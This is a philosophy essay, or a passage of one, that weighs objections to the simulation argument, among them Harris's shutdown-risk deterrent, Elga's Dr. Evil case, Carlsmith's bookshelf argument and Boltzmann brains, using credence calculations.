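Simulators might also hold back out of fear for themselves. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, assumes that sims can be conscious and argues that advanced civilizations would still be unlikely to make them:

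1. Sims with advanced technology could make sims of their own, which could make more in turn.
2. All of these simulations ultimately run on computers in the unsimulated world, whose power is finite.
3. The nesting therefore can't go on forever. If nobody stops it, someone will eventually start a simulation that those computers can't support, and whole simulated civilizations may cease to exist.
4. A civilization that doesn't know whether it is simulated therefore takes a risk with its own survival if it makes conscious sims.
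5. Every advanced civilization faces the same risk, so most will decide against it.

A simulated civilization could risk being shut down even if its simulators have the resources to run the simulation it creates, because the sims in that simulation might create another that exceeds those resources. The simulators might also foresee this and shut the civilization down early. Greene, from whom Harris takes the idea of a shutdown risk, notes that programmers today normally terminate a program that exhausts its resources. Simulators could instead alter the program, perhaps by making the sims lose interest in building simulations, but that could ruin the research they were running it for.

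One objection is that human beings have been reckless about nuclear weapons and climate change, so they might be reckless about simulations too. Harris answers that those are largely problems of collective action, in which each country does better by being reckless whatever the others do, whereas each civilization has a selfish reason not to make simulations. Even if its own computers seemed powerful enough, a civilization couldn't rely on that, because if it is simulated, what it knows about computing power may apply only inside the simulation.

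Bostrom thinks simulators could limit how much computing their sims use, or end a simulation soon after it starts to need too much. Most civilizations would then be simulated but never run simulations of their own. This makes Harris's fear reasonable for a civilization that might be simulated. But it also means there could be a huge number of sims without deep nesting.

A shutdown doesn't remove many sims from the count, either. If a simulation ends when its inhabitants start one of their own, billions of people with experiences like ours may already have lived in it. Harris's argument therefore depends mainly on nearly all civilizations being deterred from making sims.

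If one civilization in a hundred becomes technologically mature, and half of those would, without this fear, each run a million full-sized simulations, there would be 5,000 sims for every nonsim. If fear stopped 99.9 percent of the willing civilizations, there would still be five sims for every nonsim. Fear would have to stop all but one in 5,000 of them to make the numbers equal. Those that went ahead in the unsimulated world would be in no danger, since nobody could shut them down.

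Harris can reply that if the reasoning is sound for one civilization, it is sound for all of them, so perhaps it would stop almost all of them from creating simulations. I might give that a 20 percent chance. If my creation estimate was 50 percent before I considered the risk, it would fall to 40 percent, and Chalmers's total from 25 to 20 percent. Harris concludes only that it is premature to give the simulation hypothesis a relatively high probability.

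A deterrent that worked would also seem to undermine itself. If almost nobody makes sims, a civilization that knows this has little reason to think it is simulated, and so has little to fear from making some. But Greene points out that when a civilization decides to make sims, it gains evidence that others like it do the same, which raises the chance that it is simulated and brings the danger back.

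He illustrates this with Margaret, a programmer who can simulate her own past millions of times. Her program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. If she decides to run it, she is probably a sim whose simulation is about to end. If she decides not to, she is probably not a sim, and running it would probably have been safe. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) disputes the common assumption that finding many simulations must make it more likely that we are in one. If Thomas is right, the danger need not return in the way Greene describes.

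### Ten percent of ten percent

Chalmers thinks even a sceptic should give each hypothesis 10 percent because both are "serious and grounded". Godfrey-Smith thinks the chance is far below 10 percent that someone would make many billions of people, along with surroundings detailed enough for all their hot showers, skateboard crashes and lungfuls of smoke. These experiences involve sensors all over the body, and he thinks progress in visual virtual reality makes them look easier to simulate than they are. He adds that the simulators would need a peculiar malice to include things like malaria.

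A lack of motive could explain such a low figure if we are the only civilization that might ever make sims. That explanation is harder to defend if there are many others, because their motives may differ from ours. In the worked example for Bostrom's formula, only one civilization in 10,000 made any sims, and sims still outnumbered nonsims by 100 to 1. Godfrey-Smith therefore needs an obstacle that stops almost every civilization, and cost is a more plausible one than lack of motive.

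Simulating showers and skateboards may not take that much computing power, though. Chalmers points out that a pure sim needs only a simulated brain that gets warm or jolts around. If a program can already produce a humanlike mind, adding the signals from its skin and lungs seems to take little more computing power. Simulating consistent surroundings for billions of people would take more, but Bostrom's shortcuts might reduce that too.

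Chalmers's other defense is that his conclusion already allows for unwilling simulators. This supports his claim that either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims, but it doesn't justify his 25 percent credence, which also relies on a 50 percent estimate that someone will create large numbers of sims. That estimate needs a separate reason. The scientific uses of simulation make it more likely that someone will do so, but they don't establish whether the chance is 50 percent or 5 percent.

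## If most beings like us are simulated, are we probably simulated?

Even if most humanlike beings are sims, it takes a further step to conclude that we are probably sims ourselves. Chalmers takes that step with the indifference principle. He states it first for "me-like" beings, whose experiences are exactly the same as mine. If I am certain that a fraction x of them are sims, my credence that I am a sim should also be x:

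Cr(sim | f_sim = x) = x

Cr stands for rational credence, the vertical bar means "given that", and f_sim is here the fraction of me-like beings who are sims. If I don't know the fraction, it follows that my credence should equal its expected value:

Cr(sim) = E(f_sim)

Few sims, if any, are likely to have exactly my experiences, so Chalmers extends the principle to humanlike beings. He argues that the expected fraction of sims is the same among humanlike beings as among beings with exactly my experiences. If it were higher among beings with my experiences, something in my experience would be a sim sign, but humanlike beings already share all my major sim signs and nonsim signs.

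Philosophers sometimes reject indifference principles, but Chalmers doesn't need a strict one. He needs only a presumption that we are equally likely to be any of the beings like us, unless we have a special reason to favor some of them. A critic then has to find a reason to think we are not simulated that is strong enough to outweigh how few of those beings are unsimulated.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

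The best-known test case comes from the philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. It has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and the duplicate has exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender, the Force will torture him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender. (Chalmers retells the story with ten duplicates, which makes Dr. Evil ten times as likely to be a duplicate.)

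Many philosophers think the original still has reason to believe he is the original, because he remembers growing up as an evil mastermind. Elga replies that we should normally trust our memories, but not when we know that somebody else has the same memories and is wrong to trust them.

That may show that Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is, but not that the odds are exactly even. For this, Elga uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes up:

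1. His credence in heads should be 10 percent, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. It should still be 10 percent if he finds out that he is Al, because the researchers made the duplicate either way.
3. It should also be 10 percent if he finds out that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads, *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

Claim 2 makes "Al and tails" nine times as likely as "Al and heads", and claim 3 makes "duplicate and tails" nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45 percent each. "Al and heads" gets 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for "duplicate and heads", so Al should be 50 percent confident that he is Al.

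Claim 3 is the controversial one. Elga defends it by supposing that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. He argues that Al learns nothing new about the coin by waking up. Someone who trusts his memory of being Al would instead conclude that the coin landed heads, even though that was unlikely. It seems strange to learn about a coin this way, but a person who already rejects indifference could accept it.

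Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A gambler with a fair die knows the odds, whereas Dr. Evil doesn't know who he is, and it isn't obvious that ignorance justifies a credence of exactly one half. But Chalmers doesn't need exact figures. If there are a thousand sims for every nonsim, he need only claim that it would be unreasonable to feel sure of being a nonsim.

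### Evidence that a sim would lack

Weatherson's earlier paper *Are You a Sim?* (2003) showed that a careless indifference principle leads to absurd results. Suppose a woman knows that more than 90 percent of humanlike beings are sims. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking vodka in a rocking chair, watching baseball and listening to bootleg recordings, and she is fairly sure that nobody else has had exactly that experience. Weatherson defines a "suman" as a nonsim who has had this experience or a sim who hasn't. Hardly anyone has had it, so nearly all sims are sumans, and so more than 85 percent of humanlike beings are sumans.

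If she applies the principle to both facts, she should be over 90 percent confident that she is a sim and over 85 percent confident that she is a suman. But no one who is both has ever had that experience, so she would have to be at least 75 percent confident that she didn't have the evening she remembers.

Chalmers says some of Weatherson's problems don't arise for me-like beings, and this seems to be one of them. Everyone with exactly her experiences has had that evening. If 90 percent of those beings are sims, only 10 percent are sumans, and the two figures are consistent.

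A harder problem is that sims and nonsims might have different evidence even if their experiences are the same. Weatherson suggests that someone who sees a dagger has evidence that a sim "seeing" a simulated dagger lacks, whether or not the sim can tell. He concludes only that nobody has shown it is irrational to be confident that we are nonsims. He also points out that having no reason to think our evidence favors one side is different from having a reason to think it favors neither. Chalmers's presumption of indifference doesn't fully answer this, because it treats the lack of a special reason as grounds for equal odds.

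Peacocke (2024) goes further. As Chalmers summarizes the argument, seeing a cube gives me evidence that lets me know there is a cube in front of me. I can also know, by philosophical reflection, that a simulation would contain no real cubes. I can therefore know that I am not in a simulation.

Chalmers could reply that simulated cubes are real, but he doesn't want to assume simulation realism at this point. He asks us to suppose that nine out of ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms that look exactly like real ones, and that I happen to be looking at a real one. Even if the zebra itself is part of my evidence, I should be 90 percent confident that it is a hologram, because I know how common holograms are. The same is true if every zoo zebra is a hologram in nine out of ten countries and I have no reason to think my country is special. Chalmers then replaces countries with worlds and zebras with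 tables. If all the apparent tables in nine out of ten worlds are simulated, I should be 90 percent confident that my table is.

Most philosophers who count the zebra as evidence can accept this, since they allow other evidence to defeat what we see. Chalmers mentions Maria Lasonen-Aarnio as an exception. She holds that a person might still *know* they were seeing a zebra, but even she thinks it would be unreasonable to believe it. Chalmers adds that Peacocke doesn't address the simulation argument, the argument that makes sims comparable to common holograms.

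The zebra case is convincing if we already know that most humanlike beings are sims, but it is less decisive for someone who, like Chalmers, gives that only about a 25 percent chance. Suppose there is a one in four chance that nine out of ten zebras are holograms, and otherwise all of them are real. Before I look, I have a 22.5 percent chance of seeing a hologram. If I then count the fact that I see a real zebra as evidence, the chance that most zebras are holograms falls to about 3 percent, because I am much more likely to see a real zebra if all zebras are real. Chalmers would have to say that a one in four chance of widespread holograms is enough to stop me from counting that fact as evidence. This is plausible, but the original example doesn't establish it.

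Thomas gives an example that simulation realism doesn't easily deal with. We ordinarily claim to know that the universe is vast and was mostly lifeless for billions of years. Simulators could save computing power by simulating only the inhabited part and faking the rest. If our evidence includes the actual vastness of the universe, and not just its appearance, most sims lack that evidence. Bostrom replies to this kind of objection that we can't trust appearances in a world where illusions are everywhere. Thomas tentatively agrees, and suggests that even a nonsim whose evidence favors being a nonsim might reasonably doubt it.

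### Squid-people and bookshelves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds a different gap in the argument. Suppose we learn that the universe is finite and that humans are the only intelligent life in it. Suppose also that our descendants will run an enormous number of simulations, but the law will allow them to simulate only squid-people with tentacles. Most people who ever live would then be sims, but we can see that we have arms, so we would know that we aren't among them.

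Carlsmith thinks simulations of our own century pose the same problem. Our descendants might try to reproduce it accurately, but they will have lost many details, such as which books are on his shelf. Suppose he draws a map of the world, starting with the books he can see and adding the future simulations later. None of the sims on the map sees those books, so he can still tell where he is. He calls arguments that we can't find ourselves on our own map "Type 1", and thinks they fail unless some sims have exactly our experiences.

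Carlsmith admits that pointing at a bookshelf to show that you aren't a sim feels like cheating. In another of his cases, a scientist is about to press a button that creates nine sims with her current experiences. The copies are perfect except for the random specks of light in her visual field. It would be silly for her to point to one of the specks as proof that she isn't a sim, and Carlsmith thinks the books are no better as proof.

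His "Type 2" argument explains why, using prior probabilities, which are the credences we should have before making any observations. If a world has one unsimulated 21st century and nine simulated ones, Carlsmith's bookshelf could be in any of the ten. Nothing about the books makes them more likely to be in the unsimulated century, so each century has a prior probability of 10 percent. Seeing the books doesn't change this, because he would see them in all ten cases, so he should be 90 percent confident that he is a sim. He was wrong to be so sure of his map, because nine other maps with the same structure were just as likely.

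Chalmers's step from me-like to humanlike beings seems to need something similar. On Carlsmith's first map, most humanlike beings are sims, but nobody with exactly Carlsmith's experiences is. The *expected* fraction of sims can still be the same in both groups, but only if Carlsmith gives enough credence to maps on which his bookshelf is in a simulation. The Type 2 argument gives him a reason to do that.

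Carlsmith has doubts about this argument too. It depends on which worlds count as similar in structure, and people could reasonably disagree about that. A world where humans simulate squid-people might be comparable to one where some other animal simulates humans and misleads them into expecting to simulate squid-people. If so, even a strict squid-only law wouldn't show that we are nonsims. Suppose the first kind of world is ten times as likely as any particular version of the second, but the second has a thousand versions, one for each simulated planet that could be ours. The odds that we are sims are then 1,000 to 10, so we should be about 99 percent confident that we are.

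With enough sims, this reasoning could outweigh almost any evidence. Even if we had scientific evidence that simulations were hopelessly impractical, we could imagine an advanced civilization simulating a vast number of people with the same evidence. Carlsmith notes that we could give such worlds a very low prior probability, since they contain far more people than ours appears to, but he remains wary of where the reasoning leads.

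### Why Thomas gets a higher number

Thomas argues that we are much more likely to be sims than nonsims, even if it is doubtful that anyone makes sims. He considers how many sims we should expect *if we are not sims ourselves*, and gives an example in which, on that condition, there is a 90 percent chance that there are no humanlike sims and a 10 percent chance that there are 100 for every nonsim. The expected ratio of sims to nonsims is then 10 to 1, and he proves that the odds that we are sims must be at least that high.

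To illustrate the proof, suppose we give 9 units of credence to "there are no sims, and we are nonsims" and 1 unit to "there are many sims, and we are nonsims". If there are many sims, we are 100 times as likely to be sims as nonsims, so "there are many sims, and we are sims" gets 100 units. Our credence that we are sims is then 100 out of 110 units, or about 91 percent.

With similar figures on Chalmers's method, if my overall credence that there are many sims is 10 percent, my credence that I am one of them is 100/101 of that, or 9.9 percent. The two methods differ because Thomas's 10 percent is conditional on our being nonsims.

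Carlsmith objects to keeping that figure fixed. If there were many sims, we would almost certainly be among them, so supposing that we are nonsims should make us doubt that there are many. By Chalmers's method, someone with a 10 percent credence in many sims should lower it to about 0.1 percent on learning that we are nonsims. Carlsmith admits that such confidence about what civilizations do with their computers seems presumptuous, but he finds it easier to accept than near certainty that we are sims.

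### The sims we create

Chalmers considers the separate objection that we know we aren't the sims we create. If I create a trillion sims, I can't be one of them, because I can't create myself. Bostrom disagrees for the case where the sims are perfect copies of me that also seem to remember creating a trillion sims. He thinks I should then be much more confident that I'm one of the copies.

Chalmers says this inference is controversial, and that most of the sims we create would presumably differ from us. But knowing that we aren't those sims may not help much. Suppose I press a red button and create a trillion sims who each experience pressing a green one. I know I'm not one of them. But for all I know, a nonsim who pressed a green button created a trillion sims who each experience pressing a red one. Chalmers thinks I might reasonably become confident that I am a sim, though not one of those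 I created. Carlsmith's squid-people example raises much the same issue.

Chalmers avoids the objection by not counting any sims that we create, directly or indirectly. His argument then depends on sims that others create, which makes the *We are alone* sim blocker more important.

He also distinguishes two versions of the simulation argument. The first-person version starts from the prediction that *we* will create many sims. Its conclusion is that most humanlike beings will be sims, and so we probably are too. He prefers the impersonal version, which is about what humanlike beings in general can and will do.

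Thomas argues that running lots of simulations might make us less confident that we are in one, although the first-person version suggests the opposite. Suppose people in the unsimulated world create 100 simulated worlds, people in each of those create 100 more, and the process stops there. There are 10,101 worlds in total, and about 99 percent of them contain no simulations. If all the worlds have equal populations, the chance that ours is the unsimulated one is 1 in 10,101. If we then find that our world contains simulations, it must be one of only 101, so the chance rises to 1 in 101. We would still probably be sims, but we would be about 100 times as likely to be nonsims as before the discovery.

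In this example, we already know how many simulations there are. In real life, creating conscious sims would also show that they are possible, which would raise Chalmers's estimate of that possibility. So our own simulations could support the impersonal argument, even though we know we aren't in them, because they would be evidence of what beings like us can do.

### What our world can tell us about a simulator's world

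The physicist Max Tegmark objects that if we are simulated, the relevant computing power is that of the universe running the simulation, not ours, and we know almost nothing about that universe. Kit Wilson's 2022 Times review of *Reality+* makes a similar objection.

Chalmers grants that this may be a problem for the first-person argument. But he thinks the impersonal version avoids it, because if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours, and if humans can create them, so can other humanlike beings. This is right about whether simulations are possible, but less clearly right about how many there could be. A simulator's computer has to be powerful enough to run everything that happens in our world, but nobody here has yet run a humanlike sim, let alone billions.

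Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom trusts some evidence and ignores the rest. Bostrom relies on scientific evidence that future computers could run huge numbers of simulations. But the indifference principle applies only if we have no evidence about whether we are simulated, so he must set aside our evidence that we have physical hands. Birch argues that this evidence is surely at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computing. If we are simulated, Birch says, simulating just one person might take a computer the size of a galaxy.

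Birch compares our situation to being told that 60 percent of people carry a certain stretch of DNA, when only non-carriers are reliably told the truth. If I'm a carrier, the real figure could be anything, so he sees no reason why I should be at least 60 percent confident that I'm a carrier. Likewise, perhaps only beings who aren't simulated can rely on what they learn about computing power.

Chalmers replies that we are probably in a simulation whether or not our evidence about computing power is heavily misleading. If it is, he says, the most likely reason is that we are in a simulation. If it isn't, the original argument applies.

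Both halves of this reply are open to doubt. Scientists might have underestimated how much computing a brain needs, in which case their evidence would be misleading even if we are not simulated. And if nonsims are more likely than sims to have accurate evidence, supposing that ours is accurate makes it more likely that we are nonsims. Suppose there are a thousand sims for every nonsim, and all the nonsims have accurate evidence. If one sim in 100 also has accurate evidence, such sims outnumber nonsims by ten to one, but if only one in 10,000 does, nonsims outnumber them by ten to one. The reply therefore works best if simulators tend to give their sims laws of physics like their own, as they might if they were studying their own history.

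### Memory and Boltzmann brains

Godfrey-Smith extends this worry from computing power to everything we think we know. If I suspect that I'm in a simulation, he argues, I should also suspect that somebody made up my memories and that my background knowledge is worthless. He sees no reason to think that simulators like the aliens in the film *Dark City*, who alter people's memories as part of an experiment, are less likely than any other kind. My beliefs about what simulators want, which the simulation argument depends on, would then be unreliable too.

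He draws a parallel with Boltzmann brains, which are short-lived brains with false memories that form through random physical processes. Some physical theories predict infinitely many of them in an infinite space, which raises the question of whether I am one. In *Reality+*, Chalmers follows the physicist Sean Carroll in calling the belief that I am one "cognitively unstable". If I am a Boltzmann brain, I never really studied physics, so I have no reason to believe the theories that made me think I was one.

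Chalmers took Godfrey-Smith to be saying that the simulation hypothesis is unstable in the same way, but Godfrey-Smith says that isn't his view, because he rejects Carroll's reasoning. He argues that if physics gives us grounds to think that many minds like ours are mistaken, we can't regain our old confidence by pointing out that those grounds are now in doubt too. He claims only that if Carroll's reasoning rules out Boltzmann brains, it also rules out the simulation hypothesis.

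Chalmers replies that the two cases differ because of simulation realism. On this view, if I'm in a typical simulation, the physics I studied correctly describes the world around me, and I really did study it. I can therefore suspect that I'm a sim without doubting my memory or my science. He thinks many everyday beliefs would be true even in a simulation of only part of the world.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that a person *can* keep trusting their memories, but he asks what reason they would have to do so if hidden agents with unknown motives controlled them. Simulation realism doesn't provide one, because it implies that if I had breakfast in a simulation this morning, the breakfast was real, but not that the simulation was running this morning.

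Chalmers's point that detailed memories are hard to fake helps a little here. Simulators who wanted to learn from a simulated history would also have little reason to tamper with people's memories of it. But both replies rely on our beliefs about computers and about why people run simulations, and Godfrey-Smith's question applies to those beliefs too.
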